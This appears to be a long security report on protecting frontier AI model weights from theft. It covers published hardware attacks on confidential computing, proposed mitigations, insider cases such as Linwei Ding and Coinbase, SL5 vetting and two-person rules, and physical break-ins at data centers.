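Attestation shows that a genuine chip is running the expected software, but not whether the software has flaws, where the machine is, or who can open its case. It also depends on signing keys that have to stay secret, and in 2025 researchers extracted some of those keys.

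With confidential computing, a developer no longer has to trust most of the administrators and privileged programs that could otherwise read the server's memory. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported that RAND had called for stronger protection, in the form of hardware that could decrypt weights for processing without ever letting the decrypted weights leave, and described this as a special application of confidential computing.

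Many specialists now consider confidential computing a priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The paper also notes that OpenAI has called for extending confidential computing to AI accelerators, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models.

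### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In all three attacks, researchers placed a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. They exploited the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which can reveal information to someone with access to the memory traffic.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham in England developed Battering RAM. In 2024, they had broken AMD's protections with BadRAM, an attack that used $10 worth of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. In September 2025, KU Leuven announced that Battering RAM got past current defenses on both companies' servers with a device costing less than €50. According to Intel (2025), the attack let the researchers read and change memory protected by SGX, Intel's system for isolating individual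 programs.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only read memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the team extracted the key an SGX machine uses for attestation. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* says extracting the key took up to 45 minutes.

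Battering RAM and WireTap both worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Intel says in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. In October, several members of the WireTap team published the TEE.fail attack, which works on DDR5, the type of memory that replaced DDR4. For about a month before that, a company with newer servers could have concluded that it was safe.

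In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) watched a server's memory with equipment that cost under $1,000. They report that earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They attacked fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server chips, and Intel's announcement also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6. The attack affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, as well as Intel's SGX.

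| Attack | Protection defeated | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | The server's memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | The server's memory and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

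Reports differ on how long TEE.fail takes. A news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says about 15 minutes. Either would fit easily into a maintenance visit. But the attacker also has to develop the method, reach the right server and control its operating system. A technician may be able to open the case but lack an administrator's password, whereas the company that runs the data center has both kinds of access.

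RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, could afford these attacks, but a rogue insider (OC3) or an intelligence service (OC4 or OC5) is more likely to have the access and skill the attacks require.

KU Leuven says that someone with access to the motherboard could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and that an attacker might get that access through maintenance staff or government surveillance, for example. Software may not detect the device, but anyone who opens the server while it is in place can see it. Installing it would also normally require shutting the server down. An operator that checks every shutdown and case opening against repair orders, and inspects the server afterward, has a reasonable chance of noticing the tampering.

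None of the teams stole an AI model. TEE.fail's equipment monitored only one memory channel, on machines with as many as 16, and it did not read the GPUs' own memory, which holds most of a running model's weights. As with covert channels and side channels, a cryptographic key is a more realistic target than the weights.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

Chuang and colleagues could use the Intel key to sign any attestation, so they could make an ordinary, unprotected machine pass as a secure one. The key came from a server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, so checking for the latest security updates would not have exposed the fraud.

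The forgery also undermined Nvidia's version of confidential computing. The researchers presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as if it belonged to their own. They then ran GPU workloads, including a web interface for a language model, without any of the protection the attestation is supposed to certify. They did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU or break its encryption, because they had already broken the processor's half of the check.

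For a developer, this is more serious than the loss of one server. If its system releases the weights to any machine with a valid attestation, an attacker could use a forged attestation to have them sent to a machine that doesn't protect them. The attacker could also take the key from a genuine chip in somebody else's building, where the developer's guards can't protect it.

Better protection for attestation keys would not prevent every attack. In another test, Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose members all share one master key. They extracted a private key directly from a protected program and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. A key that decrypts model weights could be stolen in a similar way if a protected program on an affected server handled it.

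Most of the systems they tested were blockchain services, which let strangers join with their own hardware and rely on attestation to stop them from cheating. A well-run AI developer knows where its servers are and who owns them, so it doesn't have to rely on attestation as much. According to the forum post, one of the demonstrations used a non-production copy of the service being tested.

### The manufacturers' reply

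The chipmakers do not dispute the results. Intel replied that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against tampering, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to list the DDR4 attacks in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Nvidia's GPUs are also not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of those GPUs.

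This is reasonable for most cloud customers. A hospital that rents servers from a large provider mainly needs protection from other customers, hackers and curious administrators, which confidential computing still provides. To use TEE.fail, an attacker would have to get into a guarded building, find the hospital's data among thousands of servers and take over the operating system. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, also describes machines in tightly guarded data centers as harder to attack this way. Customers also benefit from the trade-off behind the weakness, which gave up stronger encryption to protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, an earlier version of SGX had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version supports up to a terabyte.

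Excluding physical attacks is harder to defend when manufacturers recommend the technology for exposed places. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that confidential computing has been presented for nearly a decade as a way to protect data even from the underlying infrastructure, yet its threat models have always left out physical attacks. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all promote their products for servers at the network edge, often in remote locations where physical access is a leading threat. It found that none of the three disclosed the exclusion prominently, and that more than a dozen other organizations had given confusing, misleading or false assurances about the protection.

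A lab that expects a state to try to steal its weights has to account for physical attacks. A state might recruit a technician who already has permission to open the servers. It might also have legal power over the company that runs the building, so the guards and administrators could be working for the attacker. Keeping the weights in buildings that the lab or a trusted partner controls removes some of this risk. A chipmaker can fairly say that its product doesn't protect against the rest, but the lab still needs some other defense against it.

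The problem is worst when the weights leave the developer's own sites. Gekker and colleagues argue that confidential computing could let a company run a secret model on a customer's premises, or on an internet provider's equipment, and still keep control of the weights. That is probably right if the customer only inspects the operating system, but the 2025 attacks suggest it is wrong for the server processors now on sale if the customer can open the server and has a government's help. Until that changes, a developer should put a frontier model in such places only if it would trust the people there with the weights.

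### What changed in 2026

The chips' memory encryption still has the same weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to fix existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor*, which appeared in September 2026, still describes the remedy as a change to the processor's hardware.

Nvidia's encrypted links between chips improve security. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment, Hermes, in which researchers recovered neural networks exactly from traffic on the link between a computer and its GPU. Encrypting that link should make traffic recorded this way useless to an attacker. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the encryption also covers the links between GPUs, and on the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 it covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

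This protection still does not cover traffic between racks, and a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,400 such racks. A developer has to encrypt the network between them separately. Jain and colleagues also warn that one machine without confidential computing is enough to break the protection for a model that runs across many machines.

Support also varies by manufacturer. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 notes that Google's TPUs did not yet support the technology at the time of the post, although Anthropic trains and runs models on TPUs as well as on Amazon and Nvidia chips. Gekker and colleagues add that no common standard exists for checking attestations from different chips. They also find that most work so far covers finished models, although training systems hold equally sensitive material, including checkpoints.

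Another obstacle is that confidential computing slows responses. Jain and colleagues cite measurements in which it added about 10 to 20 percent to response times, and they say that most companies still run their models without it.

Some attacks on attestation do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors, an older generation. The chip derives the keys that sign its attestations from this secret. A developer that relies on attestation should therefore remove machines with older chips from its trusted list, even if nobody could have physically tampered with them.

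### Trusting only known machines

The quickest remedy is to trust only specific chips instead of every genuine one. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users keep a list of individual processors in physically secure places and send secrets only to those. Intel says that the owner of a data center can identify its machines by their certificates during attestation. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization vouch for machines alongside the chipmaker.

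This would be easier for an AI developer than for a blockchain network, because the developer already needs an inventory of its accelerators and servers. It would prevent an attacker from obtaining weights with a key from a server that isn't on the developer's list. It would not help if someone extracted the key from a listed server, so the developer also has to control who opens those servers. After any unexplained access, it should remove the server from the list until someone has inspected it.

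After the attacks, several blockchain projects were adopting such lists or checks on a machine's location. No public evidence yet shows how well these measures work against a determined attacker, but they need no new chips and address the most far-reaching consequence of TEE.fail.

### Software obfuscation

CloakLM, a program that Jain and colleagues at Georgia Tech published in June 2026, scatters a model's weights around the GPU's memory and regularly moves them. Someone who copies the memory gets the weights in the wrong order, with nothing to show how they fit together. CloakLM also fills the link between the computer and the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down copying.

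The team tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs running models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. On an unprotected system, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The team found no measurable slowdown in the model's answers when CloakLM moved the weights infrequently, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. At that rate, loading the 225-gigabyte *FlashNext-RL* checkpoint would take about four minutes longer.

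The results are weaker evidence of protection against a state. Eight hours is short for an attacker who has years, and the test used existing methods designed for weights that are in order. Jain and colleagues aim to make rebuilding a model harder than training a new one, but the failure of an eight-hour attack doesn't show that they have succeeded. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

The CloakLM evaluation also used a software simulation of the Hermes attack, on a small program that sorts inputs into two classes, rather than traffic recorded from a real link. CloakLM cut the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Nobody has shown the same result for a physical attack on a large language model.

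CloakLM's main limitation is that it trusts the host computer, including its operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could find out where the weights are. CloakLM is worth considering as an extra layer on accelerators without confidential computing, but not as a replacement for confidential computing.

### Accelerators that isolate their own memory

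TEE.fail could bypass Nvidia's protection without attacking a GPU because the GPU depends on the processor next to it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the confidential virtual machine on the processor has full power to configure the GPU. An accelerator that enforced its own isolation and accepted weights only over a connection it had secured itself would depend much less on the processor.

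Accelerators are harder to attack this way. The attacks on servers went through removable memory modules, in slots that a technician can reach. A data center GPU's main memory is inside the same package as the chip, and opening the package takes far more skill and could destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues argue that someone who probed the memory directly could still read the weights, but they did not test this.

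Part of this design already exists. Nvidia's GPUs can block the host's access to their memory, and the draft SL5 standard includes this among the features that developers test on delivery. But no public test has shown that a data center accelerator stays secure when the attacker controls both the processor and the server's memory. A developer could reasonably make such a test a condition of a large order, though it might have to wait for a later generation of chips.

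### Tamper-detecting enclosures

Another approach is to put the memory in a tamper-detecting enclosure. Sensors react when someone opens or drills into the enclosure, which can then erase the keys inside before the intruder gets to them. Hardware security modules already protect cryptographic keys this way.

An enclosure like this should stop attacks that require opening a server and fitting a device, as all three 2025 attacks did. Building one around a server full of accelerators is much harder because the server needs thick power cables and constant cooling. Technicians also open servers often, so the operator would need a secure way to load new keys after every legitimate repair.

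Gekker and colleagues say that FIPS 140-3, the US standard for security modules, is a good starting point but was not written with hostile states in mind. Protection against such states would also have to resist attacks that use electromagnetic emissions or power measurements. They report that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop. So far, the strong evidence that tamper detection works comes from much smaller devices.

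Seals and switches that show when a case has been opened are simpler and available sooner. They won't erase anything, and a skilled team may be able to defeat them, but they make a quick visit by a single technician riskier and let the operator see which servers to inspect. Like a full enclosure, they protect only the machines they are fitted to, so the developer would still need a list of trusted machines to reject keys from any others.

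### The secure weight module

The most ambitious proposal, which Gekker and colleagues call a secure weight module, is a single device that combines an accelerator with a tamper-resistant enclosure. The module would store the weights and do all of the model's calculations. Its hardware would allow only a few operations, such as taking in a prompt and returning an answer, and would have no command for reading out the weights.

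The argument for the module is its simplicity. Today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers to attack. Its design might also be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible, which is impractical for a general-purpose processor with billions of transistors.

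Nobody has built such a module, so the evidence consists of design arguments and experience with security modules, which contain far simpler chips. Gekker and colleagues expect a finished module to be several years from production, and they suggest aiming to slow the system by less than 10 percent. Engineers would also have to update the module's firmware and replace its keys without giving an attacker a way in.

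The proposed module only runs finished models, so it would not protect the weights during training. It also would not stop distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. Limiting what the module reveals with each answer could slow distillation, but Gekker and colleagues call it an unsolved problem for many uses.

Experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the module eighth in the same survey. That order makes sense for the next few years, because developers can already buy confidential computing and it blocks many attacks by software and remote administrators. For a lab trying to keep weights from the most capable states, the long-term case for the module is stronger, because its designers would treat the person holding the hardware as a possible attacker from the start.

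A developer that can't wait could instead put the tight restrictions around a whole facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings that only run finished models, with strictly separated systems and one-way data connections, and says companies could build them today with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends these buildings for uses such as national security and emergency response.

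## Contractors, technicians and employees with permission to enter

Even the most restricted building has to admit some people, such as the technicians who replace failed accelerators. Their job requires them to pass the guards and open servers, so locks and guards offer no protection if they misuse that access. Theft by an insider also sets off fewer alarms than a break-in because most of the steps look like ordinary work.

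Two of the physical attacks described earlier involved insiders. Dutch intelligence reportedly recruited an engineer to get into Natanz, and a security supervisor played a part in the attack on Sumitomo Mitsui. The three recent cases below happened mainly over computer networks and none involved a data-center technician, so they are weak evidence of what someone can do to a server by hand. They are better evidence of how insiders avoid notice and what exposes them.

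### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorized access to confidential information about Google's chips, its machines and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. In May 2022 he began copying this information to a personal cloud account and continued for almost a year.

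The indictment refers to more than 1,000 files. Bloomberg's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that a prosecutor told the jury the engineer had transferred over 14,000, 105 of which allegedly contained trade secrets. The alleged secrets concerned chip designs and data-center software, not model weights.

Ding's motive was a second career. The head of a young Chinese technology company offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding later founded his own startup and, according to Bloomberg, told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products.

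Google had guards across the campus, cameras at most entrances, and badge restrictions on some floors, and it required employees to escort their guests. These measures did not stop Ding, because he was allowed in the building and the documents were part of his work. Google also monitored some data transfers, but he avoided immediate detection by copying material out of the documents instead of sending the originals.

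He also got around the badge system. On three days in December 2023, while he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google entrance in the US to make it look as if he was at work. Bloomberg identifies the employee as his former intern. A badge reader doesn't show who is carrying the badge, so checking that takes a guard or a camera. Google discovered the scans about three weeks later, when investigators watched the entrance footage.

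By then Google had already detected a new upload, which Ding made from China on December 2. On December 8 he told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Around December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun more than 19 months before.

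The engineer downloaded the stolen files to his own computer during the three weeks between the warning and the search. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned, after Google had questioned him. Suspending his account on December 8 would not have prevented this, because the copies were already in his personal cloud storage, but searching his history that day would have given Google a chance to recover them. A first suspicious transfer is a good reason to check everything the person has moved before accepting an explanation.

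A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge upheld the trade-secret counts but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). His sentence was one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

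His lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets, partly because much of the technology already appeared in Google's patents. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is not reassuring for defenders, because even a disorganized theft went unnoticed for more than a year and a half at a company with a large security team.

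The case applies directly to research secrets, which fit in documents, but less well to weights, because nobody could copy hundreds of gigabytes the way Ding copied text and diagrams.

### Coinbase's bribed support workers

In May 2025 the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had obtained customer data by bribing support workers outside the United States. In a regulatory filing reproduced by Thrunt, the company said the attackers appeared to have paid several contractors or employees to collect information from internal systems they needed for their jobs.

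Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* lists names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents among the stolen data, but no passwords or private keys. Thieves use such details to pose as the company and persuade customers to send them money. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that the breach affected tens of thousands of customers and could cost Coinbase up to $400 million.

The workers' motive was money. The newsletter writer Molly White notes that they reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, so a bribe worth several years' pay would be a minor expense for a criminal gang. AI developers face a similar problem, because guards, cleaners and contract technicians typically earn far less than researchers but may work closer to the machines.

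The length of the theft is harder to establish. Coinbase gave the state of Maine a breach date of December 26, 2024. White quotes a critic who accused the company of understating the problem and posted part of a customer's record with dates from February 2025. The critic also alleged that several insiders had given the attackers access over a long period. The ransom demand arrived on May 11, 2025, four and a half months after the date Coinbase gave.

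Paganini (2025) reports in *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* that Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of the workers gaining improper access in earlier months and that the company had dismissed them. The dismissals ended their access but could not recover what they had already handed over, and the attackers then demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. That December its chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

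The workers used their normal computer access, so no door or guard was involved. Each had a good reason to open some customers' records, but they misused that access through their choice of records and what they did with them. An employer can make such misuse harder by requiring an open support request for each record and limiting how many records one person can view. A copy-resistant interface similarly limits researchers who work with model weights.

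Coinbase also announced a new support center in the US. Better pay and closer supervision there might help, but people in any country can take bribes.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers could not work on the systems directly, so they passed instructions to workers in the US with security clearances, known as digital escorts, who entered the commands for them. The arrangement had lasted almost a decade.

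Many of the escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but couldn't really tell. An escort's clearance was evidence of trustworthiness, but the job also required understanding the commands.

The arrangement was a weak safeguard, but ProPublica did not report that anyone had exploited it to steal data. Microsoft wanted to use its worldwide engineering staff while meeting government rules about who could handle the data. The company said that the system complied with those rules, that it had other safeguards, and that it had told the government about the escorts. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work, and the Pentagon ordered a review.

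The access was remote, which should have made supervision easier, because a company can record every command and have a specialist check it before it runs. In a data hall, a camera can record a technician's hands but may not show what a connected laptop is doing to a server. If an escort could not judge the work from a complete written record, an escort without technical training is unlikely to do better standing beside a rack.

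### The SL5 draft's five sensitivity levels

Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a company would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the job gives to the most important models and to security-critical equipment. Engineers at outside suppliers would have levels too. The company would review each position once a year and whenever its duties changed significantly.

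Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company would then check the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use.

| Level | Background check | Obligations in the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1: ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form, with a new check every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledgment of monitoring |
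| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts; restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus interviews with the person and their references | Notice of travel; acknowledgment that some actions need a second person |
| SenL-5: custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4, with a new check every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

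Checks are repeated more often at higher levels, and the agreements at those levels add to the obligations of the lower ones. A promotion to a more sensitive job or a warning sign from monitoring would also trigger a new check. People who start work before their vetting is complete would need extra controls until it is.

Several of these obligations resemble rules that Ding broke. Google's employment agreement already barred outside work that conflicted with its business, and Google told staff to report remote work from abroad. Ding concealed his ties to both companies and had someone scan his badge while he was away. A rule that depends on honest reporting gives an employer grounds to act on a lie, but the employer has to discover the lie through other evidence, such as travel bookings made through the company, entrance footage or public business records.

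### What private vetting can't see

A private employer can confirm a candidate's degrees and past jobs, look for criminal convictions, and interview former colleagues. It normally can't search intelligence files for the candidate's name or find out whether an overseas contact works for a foreign intelligence service. Government investigators may be able to do both. An intelligence service that plants someone in a company will try to supply a believable history and references who confirm it, and private checks are least able to uncover that kind of deception.

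Thiergart and colleagues describe their system as being as close to a government clearance as a private system can feasibly get, and they leave open whether it could ever be enough against a leading state. They suggest that companies might need classified contracts, agreements to share information with the government, or new legal authority. Each would give the government more influence over who may work on frontier AI, a drawback that a developer would have to weigh against better screening.

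Government vetting has also had serious failures. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI each spied for Moscow for years while holding a high clearance. An investigation before hiring can't detect a decision the person hasn't made yet. Ding started work three years before his first upload, and there is no sign that Coinbase's support workers took their jobs in order to sell data.

Repeat checks are therefore at least as useful as the first one. Ding's theft went undiscovered for more than 19 months, so even the 18-month schedule for SenL-1 would have produced one check in that time. That check might have found his new company, whose documents mentioned his experience at Google. But those documents circulated privately and in China, and an investigator who relied on Ding's own disclosures would have missed them.

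Vetting is probably best at removing people who are easy to rule out, such as someone who lied about a conviction or is hiding a conflict of interest. Every guard and contractor is worth vetting, because it costs little per person and lengthens an attacker's search for a willing insider, but vetting should not be the main protection for the weights.

### Whether an escort can judge a technician's work

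The SL5 draft defines a Red Zone as any area where a system can process, store or reach protected information. Only SenL-5 staff could enter one unescorted. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 employees, would need a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and the company would log everything they did.

An escort who is not an engineer can still check that a technician goes to the right rack, opens only the server named in the repair order, brings no unlisted equipment and leaves with no drives. The escort can also make sure the technician is never alone. These checks would make it much harder to plant a small computer or walk out with a disk.

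Escorts need more knowledge to judge the work itself. An untrained escort can't tell a normal firmware update from a malicious one, because both look like a progress bar on a laptop. An escort might also see a device like those in the 2025 memory attacks inside an open server, but would recognize it as foreign only if they knew what belonged there. TEE.fail takes only minutes, so an escort who is briefly distracted could miss it.

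The developer can reduce how much escorts have to judge. Before a vendor's technician opens a server, staff can move its workload elsewhere, shut it down and revoke any keys it holds, so that the technician handles a machine with no readable weights. Staff can also supply the tools, spare parts and firmware, so the escort only has to confirm that the technician uses nothing else. Afterward, a specialist can inspect the server and verify its firmware before it rejoins the cluster. This takes longer than a routine repair, but it is more dependable than relying on the escort to notice a hostile action as it happens.

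Some faults appear only while a machine is running. For these repairs, the escort should be an engineer who is able to do the work and has the authority to stop it. The technician should explain each step before taking it.

Staffing is the main objection to the draft's escort rule. Suppose a large cluster needed 40 vendor repairs a day, each lasting half an hour. Escorting would take 20 staff hours a day with one escort per repair, or 40 with two. The escorts would be the same SenL-5 staff who look after the weights, and they would be poor safeguards when tired or bored. Training the developer's own technicians to do most repairs would reduce vendor visits, but those technicians would also need SenL-5 clearance.

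### The two-person rule

The SL5 draft includes a two-person rule, under which no one may enter a protected area or perform a sensitive action alone. Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Certain commands also need approval from two people, and for any operation on the weights at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The draft calls for technology to enforce the approvals, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

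Technical enforcement matters because people do each other favors. A colleague scanned Ding's badge when he asked, and the published account does not suggest that the colleague knew about the stolen files. Someone who is busy may also approve a colleague's request without reading it. A split key guarantees that two people take part, but not that the second one thinks about the request.

The rule works best against a lone insider. Requiring a second approval to copy the documents would have seriously hindered Ding, although no company could require one for every document an engineer reads. The rule suits weights better because full copies are rarely transferred for legitimate reasons.

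Collusion weakens it. The Coinbase attackers recruited several people, and someone who can afford one bribe can often afford two. NIST's guidance, which the draft includes, suggests rotating the pairs so that two conspirators can't count on working together. The number of possible pairs among n people is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

If a company has 20 custodians and picks one pair at random each day, two particular people will work together once every 190 days on average. With 100 custodians, they will do so about once every 13.5 years. Rotation in a small group can therefore delay patient conspirators by months, but it doesn't stop them. They can avoid the delay if they arrange their own shifts, so someone outside the group should draw up the schedule.

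NIST also warns that requiring two people could be dangerous when staff must respond immediately to protect public safety. A lone guard should be able to help an injured technician. The developer can let one person enter in an emergency, still require two to unlock the weights, and inspect every server in the room afterward.

### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed about limiting access to the weights to the low tens of people. The argument for a small group is partly arithmetic. If each person has the same independent chance p of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is:

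chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody publishes a reliable value for p. If it were one in a thousand, the annual risk would be about 2 percent with 20 people, 18 percent with 200 and 86 percent with 2,000. A state would search the whole group for someone with debts, a grievance or family within its reach rather than wait for a volunteer, and a larger group gives it more choice. A company can also interview 20 people every year and investigate each unusual transfer they make, which would be difficult with 2,000.

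There are practical arguments against limiting access to a few custodians. Researchers improve models by experimenting on them, and engineers have to fix failed training runs at night. If every task has to wait for a custodian, work slows down, and people may keep unofficial copies to avoid the wait, which could be less secure than the access they replaced. A small group is also easier for a foreign service to identify, and losing a few members could leave nobody able to respond to a failure.

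Much of the disagreement disappears if "access" means the ability to read or copy the complete file. With a copy-resistant interface, many people may be able to use a model while only people numbering in the low tens can export it. Limiting the number who can export seems the better target, provided the interface continues to resist copying and the count includes administrators who could give themselves export rights.

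Staff in the low tens would not be enough to run the buildings. Keeping two authorized people in one place around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff before holidays and illness. Five sites would need more than 40, not counting time spent escorting. The SL5 draft also places offices that connect to the protected network inside Red Zones, which adds to the demand. Read literally, the draft would require a researcher at a desk there to have SenL-5 clearance or a constant escort.

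Separating permission to enter a room from permission to export the weights would be more practical. Technicians and guards could then undergo the strictest vetting without holding any part of a key, and key custodians would seldom need to enter the data hall. An attacker who wanted both kinds of access would have to recruit someone from each group.

### Legal and privacy limits on monitoring

Monitoring helped expose both Ding and the Coinbase workers. According to the indictment, Google gathers badge times, login addresses and authentication records in one database, which software and human analysts search for signs of malicious activity. One check flags an account that logs in from one place while its owner's badge opens a door in another.

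The SL5 draft would increase monitoring with each level, from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest level to intensive monitoring of how custodians use restricted systems. According to NIST's guidance, resentment and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime, so personnel records can help investigators decide where to look. NIST warns that using those records could raise significant privacy concerns, and calls for lawyers and a senior privacy official to take part.

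The law also restricts how a company can screen and monitor its staff. In the US, federal law bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors, and an employer needs a candidate's written permission before buying a background report from a screening company. Discrimination law generally forbids treating employees as suspects because of their national origin. European data-protection law requires employers to show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate. A developer with staff in several countries can't apply the same rules everywhere. Thiergart and colleagues leave these national differences to a separate document.

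Screening by nationality would be poor security even where the law allowed it, because debt, ambition and resentment occur in people of every nationality. The court found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, and he wanted a job title and a company of his own. The Coinbase workers took money from criminals. Treating one group of employees as suspects also gives them a reason to resent the company.

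False alarms also limit how useful monitoring is. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees are thieves, and its monitoring flags both of them and 1 percent of everyone else. The company would have 22 people to investigate, 20 of them innocent. Each of those 20 might be interviewed or lose access for a while, and colleagues who hear about it may become less willing to report their own mistakes.

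For these reasons, a developer should monitor the weights more closely than its employees' private lives. A record of every attempt to read or move a full copy concerns few people and contains little personal information, and large transfers are rare enough for someone to review each one. The same goes for cameras pointed at racks and for logs of who opened which server. Google had records of Ding's uploads throughout, so a developer also needs to assign someone to read its records, preferably someone who doesn't report to the people being monitored.

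## Break-ins, stolen hardware and attacks on buildings

Vetting and escorts don't stop people who enter without permission. Robbers and soldiers have forced their way into data centers, thieves have taken AI hardware from trucks, and in 2026 Iranian drones damaged data centers in the Gulf. Events like these can expose model weights, but in most of the public cases the owner lost equipment or the cluster stopped working.

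### The Chicago robberies

On October 2, 2007, at least two masked men used a power saw to cut into a Chicago data center where the hosting company C I Host kept its own and its customers' servers. The company's letter to customers, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, says the robbers repeatedly used a stun gun on the night manager and hit him with a blunt instrument. ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead* reports that he was working alone and that they held him for two hours. They took at least 20 servers. According to Goodin (2007), the robbery was at least the fourth forced intrusion there in two years.

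Accounts of the loss differ. Data Center Knowledge attributes a $15,000 figure to the police, while Goodin attributes it to a customer. Miner (2007) describes about 20 high-end servers worth tens of thousands of dollars. A total of $15,000 would value each server at only $750, so that figure may cover just some of them.

*C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007) reports that the company's lawyer said the thieves were probably familiar with the building's layout and the company's operations. Such knowledge is hard to keep secret in a building that many customers and contractors visit.

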